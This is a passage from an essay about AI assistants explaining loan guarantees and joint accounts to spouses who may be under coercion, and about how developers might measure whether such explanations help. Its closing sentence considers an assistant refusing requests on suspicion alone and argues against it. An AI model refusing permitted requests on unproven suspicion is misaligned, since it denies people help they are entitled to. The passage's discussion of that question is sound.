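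That difference in cost is the best argument for using an assistant. An assistant can explain a guarantee to a wife repeatedly, at any hour and in her first language, and answer questions she was too embarrassed to ask a solicitor. She doesn't need her husband to pay for it. But if she is afraid to refuse, the assistant can't replace the private meeting she needs.

An error in an explanation about joint accounts would also mislead everyone who read it, and developers might come to treat the explanation as a formality for their own protection. A developer could guard against both problems by recording, without names, how often people change a request after reading the explanation, and by asking volunteers some weeks later whether they were glad they changed it. The follow-up would still miss most people under coercion, who have reason not to volunteer. Until there is better evidence of how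 often an assistant's suspicions are right, a developer shouldn't let it refuse requests on suspicion alone.
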